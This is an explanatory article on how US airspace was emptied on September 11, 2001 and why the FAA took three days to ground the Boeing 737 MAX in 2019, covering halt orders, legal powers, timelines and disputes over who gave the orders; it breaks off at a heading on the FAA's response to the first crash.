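# The September 11 airspace closure and the 737 MAX grounding: how an industry can be halted within hours, and whether AI could be

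## What are a ground stop, an airspace closure and a fleet grounding?

On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and emptied US airspace within a few hours. The FAA runs US air traffic control and certifies aircraft as safe to fly. In March 2019, the FAA took three days to ground a single aircraft type, the Boeing 737 MAX, after its second fatal crash in under five months. Regulators in dozens of other countries had already acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

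The contrast between 2001 and 2019 is partly explained by who made each decision and what kind of decision it was. In 2001, air traffic managers halted flying, and they routinely hold up traffic for thunderstorms and closed runways. The 2019 decision was a legal finding about a design, signed by the acting head of the FAA. This contrast bears on whether anyone could stop AI systems as quickly as the FAA stopped aircraft in 2001.

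### How controllers direct traffic, and whom they miss

Three kinds of air traffic control facility direct a flight. The tower directs aircraft on the runways and close to the airport. Approach control takes over climbing aircraft from the tower and descending aircraft from the en route center. Centers direct the long middle part of the flight, each passing the aircraft to the next as it crosses the country. The FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 527 towers, 146 approach controls and 25 centers.

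In 2001 the FAA had 22 regional centers, according to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center (the Command Center), then in Herndon, Virginia, managed the flow of traffic across the country but did not talk to individual pilots. Final responsibility lay with FAA headquarters in Washington, where an operations center received reports of accidents and hijackings. The regional centers often made decisions independently of one another, so a controller in Boston could know something that nobody in Cleveland, Herndon or Washington had heard.

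Controllers track airliners mainly by transponder, a device on the aircraft that transmits its identity and altitude. In 2001 the FAA required one on every aircraft above 10,000 feet. Without a transponder signal, a controller has only primary radar, which detects the aircraft by bouncing a radio signal off it but doesn't show its identity or altitude. According to the 9/11 Commission staff paper *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, center controllers usually kept primary radar returns off their screens, while tower and approach controllers, who deal with a wider mix of low-flying aircraft, often used them.

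Controllers speak to pilots by radio. Airline dispatchers, who follow their company's flights from an operations center, can also call the crew or send a text message. In 2001, when a pilot stopped answering, the controller would call the aircraft again and contact the airline and other pilots nearby. The 9/11 Commission found that these efforts could take five minutes or more before anyone grew alarmed.

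Air traffic controllers do not handle every flight. On an average day the FAA handles 44,360 flights, with about 5,500 aircraft in the air at the busiest moments, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers*. Centers handle every en route flight on an instrument flight plan, including practically all airline traffic. In clear weather, a private pilot may instead fly by sight, under visual flight rules. Only about one in ten of the country's 5,146 public-use airports has a tower, and from the rest such a pilot can usually take off, fly and land without speaking to a controller. The FAA counted 14.5 million visual flights in fiscal year 2024 and 16.1 million on instruments, though many of the visual flights used airports with towers. A controller cannot hold back a pilot who never asks for clearance, so to stop that pilot the FAA has to publish a notice and rely on the pilot to read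 it.

### Four kinds of halt

Four different orders can stop flights in an emergency, and news reports tend to call any of them a grounding or a shutdown. The orders differ most in what happens to aircraft already in the air.

| Halt | What the order does | Aircraft already flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground stop | Bars take-off for aircraft that meet stated criteria | Carry on |
| Order to land | Brings down aircraft in the air (on September 11, every civil aircraft over the United States) | Must land, often somewhere they had not planned to |
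| Airspace closure | Bans civil flight through a stated area, whatever the aircraft | Must leave or land |
| Fleet grounding | Bans flying one aircraft type because the type itself may be unsafe | Depends on the order; in 2019 they could finish the flight |

In the U.S. Code's *Sovereignty and use of airspace* (2021), Congress claims exclusive sovereignty over US airspace, gives citizens a right of transit through it, and tells the FAA's Administrator to assign its use by regulation or order for safety and efficiency. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, orders normally take effect after a reasonable time, and the agency must set out the facts behind them and serve them on the people affected. Subsection (c) makes an exception for emergencies. If the Administrator believes that an emergency in air safety requires immediate action, the Administrator may issue orders at once, with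 or without notice and without the usual rulemaking procedure, and must then open a proceeding on the emergency. That power dates from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, so the FAA had it in both 2001 and 2019, and a lack of authority does not explain the three days.

A **ground stop** is an everyday tool that needs no emergency decree. Under *Ground Stop(s)*, part of the FAA's handbook for its own facilities, controllers hold on the ground every aircraft that meets some criterion, such as being bound for San Francisco or due to enter one sector of airspace. The stop overrides all other traffic measures, and no aircraft it covers may leave without approval from whoever ordered the stop. A single facility may order a local stop if the effects stay inside its own area and it expects the stop to last no more than 30 minutes, but it needs the Command Center's approval to extend one.

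The Command Center orders national ground stops, the handbook's term for stops that extend beyond one facility's area, though they may concern only one airport. Managers first confer with the facilities and airlines if there is time, then send an advisory giving the reason, the time of the next update and the probability of an extension. Most of the reasons in the handbook are routine (snow clearance, severe weather, a facility that cannot do its work), and the list ends with routes lost to "catastrophic events". The FAA stopped departures across the whole country on November 13, 2026, after a communications outage. An airline can also hold its own fleet without asking permission, as American Airlines did on the morning of September 11.

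**Order to land.** Federal flight rules require pilots to follow controllers' instructions wherever controllers direct traffic, unless the pilot has an emergency, so a controller who tells a pilot to land is using ordinary authority in a very unusual way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006) also lets the military take charge of civil traffic when an attack or another threat to national security requires it. For the mainland, the decision belongs to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, or one of its regional commanders. That officer must first consult the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration, and should get the defense secretary's approval if time allows.

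The order then goes over a secure line to the Command Center, which calls back to check that it is genuine and then instructs the regional centers. Each center must keep a plan for quickly diverting or landing all aircraft, and must review it every year. A list of eight priority groups determines who may still fly. The president and air defense fighters are in the first group, air ambulances in the sixth, and ordinary airline flights in the eighth.

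**Airspace closure.** A single center can order the smallest kind of closure by declaring "ATC zero", which bars aircraft from departing, arriving or passing through its airspace until further notice. New York Center did this on September 11. For larger closures, the FAA uses its statutory power to assign airspace. The U.S. Code also directs the FAA Administrator, in consultation with the defense secretary, to mark out areas for national defense and to restrict or ban civil aircraft there that the FAA "cannot identify, locate, and control". These include private aircraft flown by sight.

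Pilots learn of such bans through published notices. Under the FAA's *Emergency Air Traffic Rules* (2014), when an emergency affects the agency's ability to run air traffic control, the Administrator issues a rule that takes effect immediately and may announce it in a notice. This procedure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency air traffic rules* (2014).

The FAA can also use these powers to reduce flights without stopping them all. In November 2025, when a government shutdown had left controllers working without pay, the FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 percent at first and by 10 percent a week later. Airlines faced penalties of up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit. The agency cited both the airspace statute and the emergency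 clause as its authority.

A **fleet grounding** is ordered by the officials who certify aircraft, rather than by traffic managers. They usually use an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule about an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Each flight that breaches a directive is a separate violation, though an owner can often get permission to fly the aircraft to a repair shop.

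The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three ways to issue a directive. Normally the agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments before it makes the rule. It can also make the rule first and request comments at the same time, or issue an emergency directive. According to *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, the agency sends an emergency directive by fax, letter or other means to all known owners and operators, and it binds only those who receive it. It applies to everyone once the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, normally within 30 days.

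On March 13, 2019, the FAA grounded the MAX by using the emergency clause directly, rather than any of these routes, in its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). In that order, the FAA's central finding was only that the two crashes had similarities that "warrant further investigation" of a possible shared cause. This arguably falls short of the unsafe condition that a directive requires, but the emergency clause needs only the Administrator's opinion that an emergency exists. Aircraft in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. An airline that disobeyed risked its operating certificate, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. An airworthiness directive came only at the end, when it replaced the emergency order under the FAA's *737 MAX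 Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) and required corrective action before the existing US aircraft flew again.

### Who answers for an aircraft type

Aviation officials call the country that certified a design the State of Design. For Boeing aircraft, that is the United States, represented by the FAA. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer must report failures and defects to the FAA and develop design changes to correct them. The FAA keeps other regulators informed. It sent them its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) on March 11, 2019, the day after the second MAX crash, and told them of its own ban in another notice on March 20 (FAA, 2019). Regulators elsewhere usually follow the certifying authority, which knows the design best and deals directly with the manufacturer.

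Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, every state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so it can keep out an aircraft type that the certifying country still considers safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this to the 737 MAX with its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), which took effect at 19:00 UTC on March 12, the day before the FAA's order. EASA acknowledged that the FAA represented the State of Design, but it acted while investigators were still looking for the exact causes. It used an emergency directive, so uncertainty about the cause did not rule out that instrument in Europe.

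The FAA certified the 737 MAX, but its grounding order could cover only US airlines, wherever they flew, and any operator's MAX in US territory. It could not stop an Indonesian airline from flying the MAX between two Indonesian cities. A worldwide grounding consists of separate national groundings, and any country's regulator can issue the first one.

### Time to order and time to comply

These halts are so different that splitting the delay in two makes them easier to compare than using a single figure. *Time to order* runs from the event that revealed the danger to the order to stop. *Time to comply* runs from that order until everything it covers has stopped.

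Suppose a small country has 80 airliners in the air when, at 9:00, two of them nearly collide because a computer at the control center is showing false positions. Managers investigate whether the fault affects every screen or just one, and at 9:40 they order all 80 aircraft to land. The last one lands at 10:55. The time to order was 40 minutes, and the time to comply was 75 minutes. Quicker managers could have shortened the time to order, but the time to comply depended mostly on how far the last aircraft was from a free runway.

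How long it takes to comply depends on the kind of halt. For a ground stop, it can take almost no time, since the pilots are waiting for clearance anyway. Under the MAX order, it took as long as the longest flight then in progress. For an order to land, the time is hard to know in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a drill of the military plan at least once a year, but nobody may ground or divert an aircraft during a drill, so the centers report only how long it takes to pass on the message.

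Time to order has a different weakness, because somebody has to decide which event revealed the danger. If a controller in the invented country had reported a false position a week earlier, a critic could fairly count from that report. For the MAX, the time to order is three days if counted from the second crash, on March 10, 2019, and 135 days if counted from the first, on October 29, 2018. The shorter count assumes that one crash was not enough reason to suspect the design, and people who have studied the case still disagree about that.

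## How was US airspace emptied on September 11, 2001?

The FAA emptied US airspace in three steps. Regional centers stopped traffic around Boston and New York a few minutes after 9:00 a.m. Eastern time. The Command Center stopped departures nationwide at 9:25, and shortly after 9:42 it ordered every civil aircraft in the air to land. Hijackers crashed four airliners that morning, three of them before the order to land. The most reliable times come from the 9/11 Commission, which reconstructed the sequence largely from recordings and radar data.

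### From the first hijacking to the order to land

At 8:14, American Airlines Flight 11 stopped answering Boston Center. The controller tried the emergency frequency, asked the airline to call the crew, and treated the flight as a radio failure even after its transponder signal stopped at 8:21. Just before 8:25, a stranger's voice on the frequency said "We have some planes", but the controller could not make out the words. A few seconds later the same voice told people not to move, and he realized the flight had been hijacked. His manager asked a specialist to replay the tape, and Boston Center did not confirm until 9:05 that the voice had said "planes", in the plural.

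Boston Center called the Command Center at 8:28, and the Command Center called FAA headquarters at 8:32. The Command Center also opened a telephone conference so that Boston could explain the problem to New York and Cleveland. But the FAA's Administrator, Jane Garvey, and her acting deputy, Monte Belger, still knew of no confirmed hijacking when they learned from television that an aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. The aircraft was American 11, which struck the North Tower at 8:46.

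By then hijackers had attacked the crew of United Airlines Flight 175. The New York Center controller responsible for that flight was also searching for American 11, and took about four minutes to notice that United 175's transponder code had changed. Shortly after 8:55 a manager at the center tried to report a second hijacking to the regional managers, who were discussing the first and refused to be disturbed. The Command Center heard of it at about 9:01. At 9:03 United 175 struck the South Tower.

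Regional air traffic control centers ordered the first halts. Boston Center stopped departures from every airport under its control, and at 9:05 New York Center closed its airspace by declaring "ATC zero". The trade newspaper *Aviation International News* (AIN) reported that New York's first spoken order came at 9:06. According to a follow-up article apparently written in the autumn of 2001 (AIN, 2007), New York Center issued a written order at 9:08 for aircraft already in its airspace to leave and for New York-bound departures in the areas of Washington and Cleveland Centers to be held. Between 9:05 and 9:10, American Airlines, which had already held its flights in the Northeast, stopped all its takeoffs, and United soon did the same.

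By 9:25 the Command Center and headquarters both knew that two aircraft had hit the towers and that a third, American Airlines Flight 77, was missing. A Command Center manager asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. While executives there discussed it, the Command Center ordered one. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, was on his first day in that job, but he was familiar with ground stops on a smaller scale. Testifying at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), he said that stops already covered Boston, New York and essentially the whole East Coast, and that the national stop was a natural extension of them.

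American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37:46. The Command Center learned of it from television news at 9:42, and Sliney ordered all FAA facilities to tell all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. He testified that the idea came from the advice of the supervisors and specialists around him. They had been "searching for something more to do" after the ground stop, and the Pentagon crash prompted the order.

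Garvey and Belger both put the order at 9:45. This hardly conflicts with the 9:42 time, which is when the news from the Pentagon arrived. *FAA Awareness*, an account of United Airlines Flight 93 that the *Rutgers Law Review* published with the original recordings, places the order "shortly after" that news. Some other official times are wrong. In *Looking Back on 9/11*, the FAA's historian, Kraus, puts the second tower strike at 8:59 and writes that headquarters heard of the Pentagon strike at 9:32, but both times are several minutes before the crashes happened.

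The formal notices came well after the order. At 10:39 the FAA published a notice to pilots that closed all US civil airports, and at 11:06 the Command Center issued Advisory 036. According to Dwyre's *Shutting Down the Sky*, a National Archives article based on FAA records, the advisory suspended operations throughout the national airspace. AIN's reporters could not determine how it differed from the earlier orders. Most of the aircraft had landed by then, following only spoken instructions.

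### How the order travelled and where the aircraft went

The Command Center's managers passed the order to the regional centers, whose controllers radioed it to each aircraft. Airlines also sent it to their crews by text message over a data link called ACARS. Bob Lamond represented business-jet operators at the Command Center, where he sat a few feet from representatives of the airlines' trade association. In AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), he said that word went out through the centers and described what followed as organized mayhem.

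Controllers were used to diverting traffic. Levin (2002), in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*, compared the task to handling violent weather over the entire country, when even one small thunderstorm can disrupt flights from coast to coast. Actual bad weather would have made the task much harder, but the sky over the crowded Northeast was clear, and September 11 was a Tuesday, one of the two least busy travel days of the week, as Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* pointed out.

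AIN reported that crews generally continued to the first suitable airport, which in most cases was their destination. Only three Southwest Airlines aircraft landed elsewhere, in Colorado Springs, Moline and Grand Rapids. Continental was stricter and ordered 100 diversions. A US Airways flight from Philadelphia to Seattle landed at Willard Airport, a small field in Illinois. Gates at the major airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals queued on the taxiways until aircraft could barely move on the ground.

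The FAA wanted flights coming in from overseas kept out altogether. Those with enough fuel could turn back. Air France recalled seven, the Polish airline LOT recalled two, and the Scandinavian airline SAS sent four to Iceland. Most of the rest landed in Canada, which took them in under Operation Yellow Ribbon.

Two weeks after the attacks, AIN put the number of flights diverted to Canada at 120, but Canadian officials later counted more than 200. The head of Canada's airline association told AIN that 70 flights had gone to the east coast, 30 to the west, and the rest to the central provinces. Several American Airlines flights from Europe landed at Gander, in Newfoundland, and at Halifax. Two Korean Air jets bound for Alaska landed at Whitehorse, in the Yukon, low on fuel and escorted by Canadian fighters. Officials took the diverted passengers through immigration and customs, searched their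 bags, and found emergency housing for those stranded.

By then Canada had closed its own airspace, within an hour of the United States, but its controllers kept working to land the diverted aircraft and domestic flights. The FAA could turn away overseas flights so abruptly only because Canada was willing to accept aircraft that the United States considered possible weapons. If Canada had refused, some of the flights would have had to land in the United States because they would not have had enough fuel to reach anywhere else.

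### How many aircraft, and how fast?

Officials first estimated that 4,300 aircraft were in the air. On September 21, 2001, Garvey told a House subcommittee that there had been 4,873 on instrument flight plans, not counting those flying by sight. The FAA then settled on 4,546 for all aircraft.

The second and third figures cannot describe the same moment, because a count of instrument flights alone should not be larger than a count of all flights. Garvey may have been using an earlier count, since the number of aircraft aloft must have fallen between the ground stop at 9:25 and the order to land, as flights arrived and none replaced them. The best supported of the three figures is 4,546. It is the FAA's corrected figure, and it fits the "more than 4,500" that Belger gave under oath and that Dwyre took from the agency's files.

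The time of the last landing is also in dispute. Belger testified that by 12:16 p.m. US airspace was empty except for military and essential emergency flights, and Dwyre gives the same minute. Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, said "shortly after noon". AIN, citing field reports and observations, had the last airliner over the continental United States landing at about 2:07 p.m. (It printed the official time as 2:16, almost certainly a slip for 12:16, since it went on to treat 2:07 as the later of the two.)

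12:16 is the better figure because the sworn testimony and the FAA's records support it. A long flight that continued to its destination might explain AIN's time, and if so, one or two planes landed after the official time. The official time can apply only to the mainland, since Honolulu was still receiving diverted flights from Asia and the Pacific at 10:45 that night. It also could not account for a private pilot flying low and by sight, out of contact with controllers.

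The table gives the time to order from four possible starting points.

| Minutes counted from | To the national ground stop (9:25) | To the order to land (9:42) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston Center recognizes a hijacking (8:25) | 60 | 77 |
| First tower struck (8:46) | 39 | 56 |
| Second tower struck (9:03) | 22 | 39 |
| Pentagon struck (9:38) | Already in force | 4 |

The second tower strike, at 9:03, is the fairest point from which to time the response. Until then, most people outside the FAA thought the first crash was an accident, and the controllers who knew about American 11 had good reason to expect an ordinary hijacking. Belger had seen dozens of hijackings in 30 years at the agency, and the procedure had always been to get the aircraft on the ground and negotiate. After the second strike, nearly everyone in the White House understood that this was an attack. The FAA ordered the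 ground stop 22 minutes after that strike and ordered aircraft to land 39 minutes after it.

Compliance took 154 minutes, from 9:42 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. In that time 4,546 aircraft landed, an average of 29.5 a minute, which matches Belger's description of roughly one landing every two seconds. If the last aircraft actually landed at 2:07 p.m., the average drops to 17 a minute.

Belger's figure is less extraordinary than it sounds, because AIN put a typical weekday at 40,000 flights, or about 28 landings a minute averaged over day and night. The strain came from so many landings being bunched together. Mineta told the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that controllers directed 700 flights to landings within minutes of the order and another 2,800 in the next 50 minutes. That second group landed at 56 a minute, twice the normal average, and many of the crews had not planned to land where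 they did. The remaining aircraft, about 1,000, landed over the last hour and a half, at around 11 a minute. Controllers also didn't have to fit departures between the arrivals, because the ground stop had halted them 17 minutes before the order to land.

### Who gave the order?

For months the public credited Mineta. In the *Washington Post*'s account, by Bob Woodward and Dan Balz, he was in a White House bunker when he shouted at Belger over the phone to bring all the planes down. When Belger said that pilots would have some discretion, Mineta swore and repeated the order. Mineta told the story to Congress and on television, and in 2003 he testified to the 9/11 Commission that he had given the FAA "the final order" at about 9:45, explaining that one crash is an accident, two are a pattern and three are a program.

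Green (2002), in *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero*, reported that aviation journalists had known for months that Woodward's account of Mineta's role was wrong. One of them, Don Phillips of the *Washington Post*, finally said so in a speech. According to Phillips, local FAA officials began bringing aircraft down in their own regions, and the Command Center and headquarters agreed to extend this to the whole country. A senior official called Mineta only after that, and Mineta approved. To fill a silence, the official added that the FAA could have let the flights go on to their destinations. Mineta thought this was still under consideration and gave his famous order to land the planes.

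Green himself credited Belger. Others have credited Garvey, who, according to AIN, gave the national ground stop verbally at 9:26 and signed the written version at 9:29. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, wrote that he had prompted the order by asking Garvey how long it would take to get everything on the ground. Farmer, Azzarello and Kara (2008), all former Commission staff, rejected both Mineta's and Clarke's claims in *Real Heroes, Fake Stories*. They wrote that "an amazing number of people took credit" when something went well that morning, but that the Commission had established that Sliney issued the order on his own initiative after he heard about the Pentagon.

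Sliney's claim is by far the strongest. He described the decision under oath, and Belger, who was sitting beside him and whom Green had credited with it, did not claim it for himself. Belger testified that the Command Center had the authority and had made the right call, and that people at the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. Mineta may well have given an order at 9:45, but by then the Command Center did not need it. His memory of the morning is also doubtful. A blog post titled *9-11* uses photographs taken in the bunker to argue that he was off by an hour, and that the approaching aircraft he remembered hearing about was United 93, not American 77.

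The AIN articles also disagree about the earlier ground stop. According to AIN's day-by-day chronology (2007), Mineta ordered it at 9:25, as his department said at the time. The Commission's account, in which the Command Center acted while headquarters was talking, is better supported and is consistent with Garvey's signature four minutes later.

At the 2004 hearing, Commissioner Slade Gorton suggested to Sliney that on one level neither decision had been his to make. Sliney replied that he was responsible for the safe and efficient operation of the airspace and believed he had the authority. He said nobody had criticized him directly, although he had heard that someone was surprised.

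### The plan nobody invoked

The government already had a plan for emptying the airspace. In June 1971 the FAA and NORAD issued Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids (SCATANA), a set of procedures for grounding all non-military aircraft once the military had confirmed a defense emergency. SCATANA replaced an earlier plan called ESCAT, a name the military has since reused for its current plan. Like the current plan, SCATANA had a priority list for who could fly afterwards.

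AIN first reported that officials had launched SCATANA's key procedures on September 11 without invoking the plan by name. In a follow-up article, it questioned whether they had the plan in mind at all. Their actions closely matched the plan's procedures, but the FAA later had to retrieve the document from its archives, and AIN thought that current officials had probably not known of it. Command Center staff said they had improvised their decisions from common sense and whatever information they had.

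Controllers had not rehearsed clearing live airspace at short notice since September 1962, according to Mola in *The Day Nobody Flew*. In that exercise, Sky Shield III, hundreds of Air Force training jets flew along airline routes so that controllers could land them as if under attack. It was one of three exercises for which the government scheduled a grounding of civil aircraft. Because of these exercises, the FAA had to stop calling September 11 the first grounding in US history and call it the first unplanned one. The military came close to using SCATANA on November 9, 1979, after an alert at NORAD, but that grounding never took full effect.

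Some senior officials may have remembered it. Mineta testified that after the Pentagon strike, he and NORAD's commander considered an emergency system for coordinating air traffic to leave the most room for air defense. He did not name the system, but his description matches it.

The FAA probably lost very little by not knowing about SCATANA, and may even have saved time. The plan depended on the military confirming an emergency, while Sliney could give his order without contacting the military. That morning the two organizations could hardly get onto the same telephone call. FAA security staff opened a conference call about the hijackings at about 9:20, but the Pentagon's officer listened only now and then because the information was poor. The Pentagon opened its own call at 9:29 and asked the FAA for an update, but got no reply because nobody had added the FAA to the call.

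### What the halt could not stop

The order to land came too late for three of the hijacked aircraft, and the hijackers flying the fourth, United 93, ignored it. United 93 had left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, and the hijackers attacked its crew over Ohio at 9:28. At 10:03, 21 minutes after Sliney's order, they crashed it into a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, because the passengers were close to breaking into the cockpit. Controllers can't land an aircraft if its pilot won't obey them, and an aviation source told Marsh, in *Put to the Test*, that they were "only observers" of the four hijackings and could do no more than move other traffic out of the way.

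An earlier ground stop would not have changed much either. American 11, United 175 and American 77 had all taken off by 8:20, before any controller knew of a hijacking. Only United 93 was still on the ground at 8:25. To keep it there, someone would have had to stop departures from Newark within 17 minutes of the first sign of a hijacking near Boston, at a time when there had been no multiple hijacking anywhere in the world for more than 30 years.

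A warning could have reached United 93 in time. At 9:07 Boston Center, which was already telling aircraft in its airspace to secure their cockpits, asked the Command Center to send the same message to flights elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Command Center acted on the request. Sliney and John White, the Command Center's manager, both testified that the request never reached them. Some FAA officials told the Commission that warning crews about security was the airlines' job.

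United dispatcher Ed Ballinger began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. He was responsible for 16 transcontinental flights, and his message to United 93 went out at 9:23. The captain read it and asked Ballinger at 9:26 to confirm it. The attack began two minutes later. If the Command Center had passed on Boston's request at once, the crew would have had about 20 minutes to prepare instead of four.

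### The military and the false reports

The remaining way to stop a hijacked aircraft was to send fighters, which required the FAA to alert the military. Under the official procedure, a controller's request went to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters, then to the Pentagon, then to the defense secretary's office for approval, and finally down NORAD's chain of command. The procedure was designed for fighters to follow a hijacked aircraft discreetly from five miles behind. Boston Center bypassed it and called NORAD's Northeast sector directly at 8:37, nine minutes before American 11 hit the North Tower. NORAD had no advance notice of the other three hijackings.

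The worst lapse was the failure to alert the military to United 93 in time, because FAA headquarters had known of the hijacking since 9:34. At 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people far higher up had to decide. At 9:49 the Command Center told headquarters that somebody would have to decide about fighters within ten minutes or so, and the official there replied that "everybody just left the room". The military first heard about United 93 from Cleveland Center at 10:07, four minutes after the crash.

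Clearing the sky may have contributed to the FAA's failure to tell the military about United 93. Belger testified that by about 9:45 his attention was entirely on getting the other aircraft down safely. He assumed that the Pentagon was listening to the hijacking conference, as it always had, and did not check. Sliney also believed that the military knew. But according to *FAA Awareness*, one Command Center manager kept reporting United 93's position to headquarters even while colleagues were passing the order to land to the centers. The executives at headquarters did not tell the military.

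The information that did reach the military was often wrong. At 9:21, 35 minutes after American 11 had hit the North Tower, Boston Center told NORAD's Northeast sector that the plane was still in the air and heading for Washington. Boston Center had heard this from FAA headquarters, and the Commission could not find where the error originated. In response, fighters took off from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia at 9:30 to get between the reported plane and Washington. The pilots mistakenly followed a standard flight plan east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

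At 9:41, Boston Center reported Delta Air Lines Flight 1989 as a possible hijacking, but nobody had hijacked it. The center suspected the flight because, like the two aircraft that had hit the towers, it was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston on a long flight west. NORAD ordered fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it. Its transponder was on the whole time, and it landed normally in Cleveland. Kraus records that after the first four hijackings, FAA headquarters received numerous reports of others in the United States and overseas.

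### Did the closure still help?

Members of Congress thought the closure might have saved lives. In the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee transcript *U.S. Representative John Mica (R-FL) Holds Hearing on Airport Security* (2001), Leonard Boswell of Iowa told Garvey that her decision had "no doubt saved countless lives", then said in his next sentence that it possibly had. The two orders may have stopped other hijackers who were on board or waiting to board, but no one has shown that there were any. Mineta, who had good reason to argue that the closure had prevented further attacks, told the Commission that the evidence was speculative at best.

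A better argument is that the closure made any hostile aircraft easier to find. At 9:42 a hijacked airliner with its transponder off was one radar return among about 4,500. Once the rest had landed, any aircraft still flying either had permission or was suspect. To make permitted flights easier to identify, the Command Center gave each one its own transponder code, linked to the reason for the flight and the names of everyone on board. The order also helped clear up false alarms, because officials could inspect a suspect aircraft, such as Delta 1989, once it had landed.

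The case of American 77 gives this argument some support. After its transponder signal stopped at 8:56, it flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without any controller noticing. In an empty sky, a fast unidentified radar return on that course would have been hard to miss. But crowding was only part of the reason controllers lost the aircraft, and emptying the sky would not have fixed the other problems. The radar software at Indianapolis Center did not display the aircraft at all for the first eight minutes. After that, controllers searched to the west, along its planned route, when it had turned back east. Nobody asked neighboring centers to switch on their primary radar and search.

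The timing is a bigger difficulty. If the first 700 landings took until 9:50 and the next 2,800 came at a steady rate, about 3,100 aircraft were still in the air when United 93 crashed. The sky was not empty enough to be useful until perhaps 10:40. Meanwhile, rerouting flights added to controllers' work. When United 93 first called Cleveland Center, its controller did not answer. He was handling 16 flights and issuing new routes because of the stops in Boston and New York. This was a few minutes before the hijacking, and an answer would hardly have prevented it, but it shows how a halt in one region can distract controllers in the next.

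Pilots of other aircraft also helped by reporting what they saw, which they couldn't have done if the sky had been completely empty. After United 93's transponder signal stopped at 9:41, Cleveland's controller tracked the plane by matching its primary radar return with sightings from nearby pilots. When controllers lost it near Pittsburgh, another pilot found it within seconds. The crew of an unarmed National Guard cargo plane that happened to be nearby identified American 77 as a Boeing 757 just before it hit the Pentagon, and later reported the smoke from United 93.

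Even with fewer aircraft flying, officials did not necessarily know where the remaining ones were. A second blog post titled *9-11* quotes Barton Gellman's biography of Vice President Dick Cheney on the scene in the White House. The FAA reported that United 93 was 80 miles from Washington, then 60, then 10, when it had already crashed. The agency was apparently projecting the plane's course forward after losing it on radar.

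The closure therefore did not help against the four hijacked aircraft, but it would have helped if a fifth had appeared later in the day. It was most useful once fighters were patrolling, and by the evening of September 12 they were patrolling over as many as 20 cities. That day two F-16s escorted a small Cessna to the ground near Martinsburg, West Virginia, for breaking the ban. AIN mentioned unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. Some private operators tried to get around the restrictions by giving false call signs, and the Command Center warned them that fighters would force down unauthorized flights and hinted at a more severe response.

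These were only the offenders somebody noticed. Boswell, who flew his own aircraft around his district in Iowa, told Garvey that he had thought about this the previous weekend, when the FAA still banned private pilots from flying by sight. He said he could have taken off from the airport in his small town and flown into a building in Des Moines or Kansas City, and he was sure nobody would have stopped him.

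## Why did the United States ground the 737 MAX after most other regulators?

In March 2019, regulators disagreed about whether the 737 MAX was dangerous, whereas hardly anyone in charge doubted the danger after the second tower strike on September 11. The FAA wanted evidence that the two MAX crashes had a common cause, and it let the aircraft keep flying for 85 hours after the second crash, until it decided it had enough. Most other regulators thought that two crashes of a new aircraft in under five months justified grounding it.

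### One sensor and two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions the new design tended to tip the nose up, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose down when the aircraft seems close to stalling. MCAS detected this from the angle at which the wing met the air, and it relied on only one sensor for that angle, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. If the sensor gave a falsely steep reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

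Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times during the flight. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash. In 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Many FAA engineers knew little more. The FAA had handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing late in certification, and its engineers examined the system in detail only after the Lion Air crash, according to a review by the Transportation Department's inspector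 general reported in the Insurance Journal (2020).

### What the FAA did after the first crash

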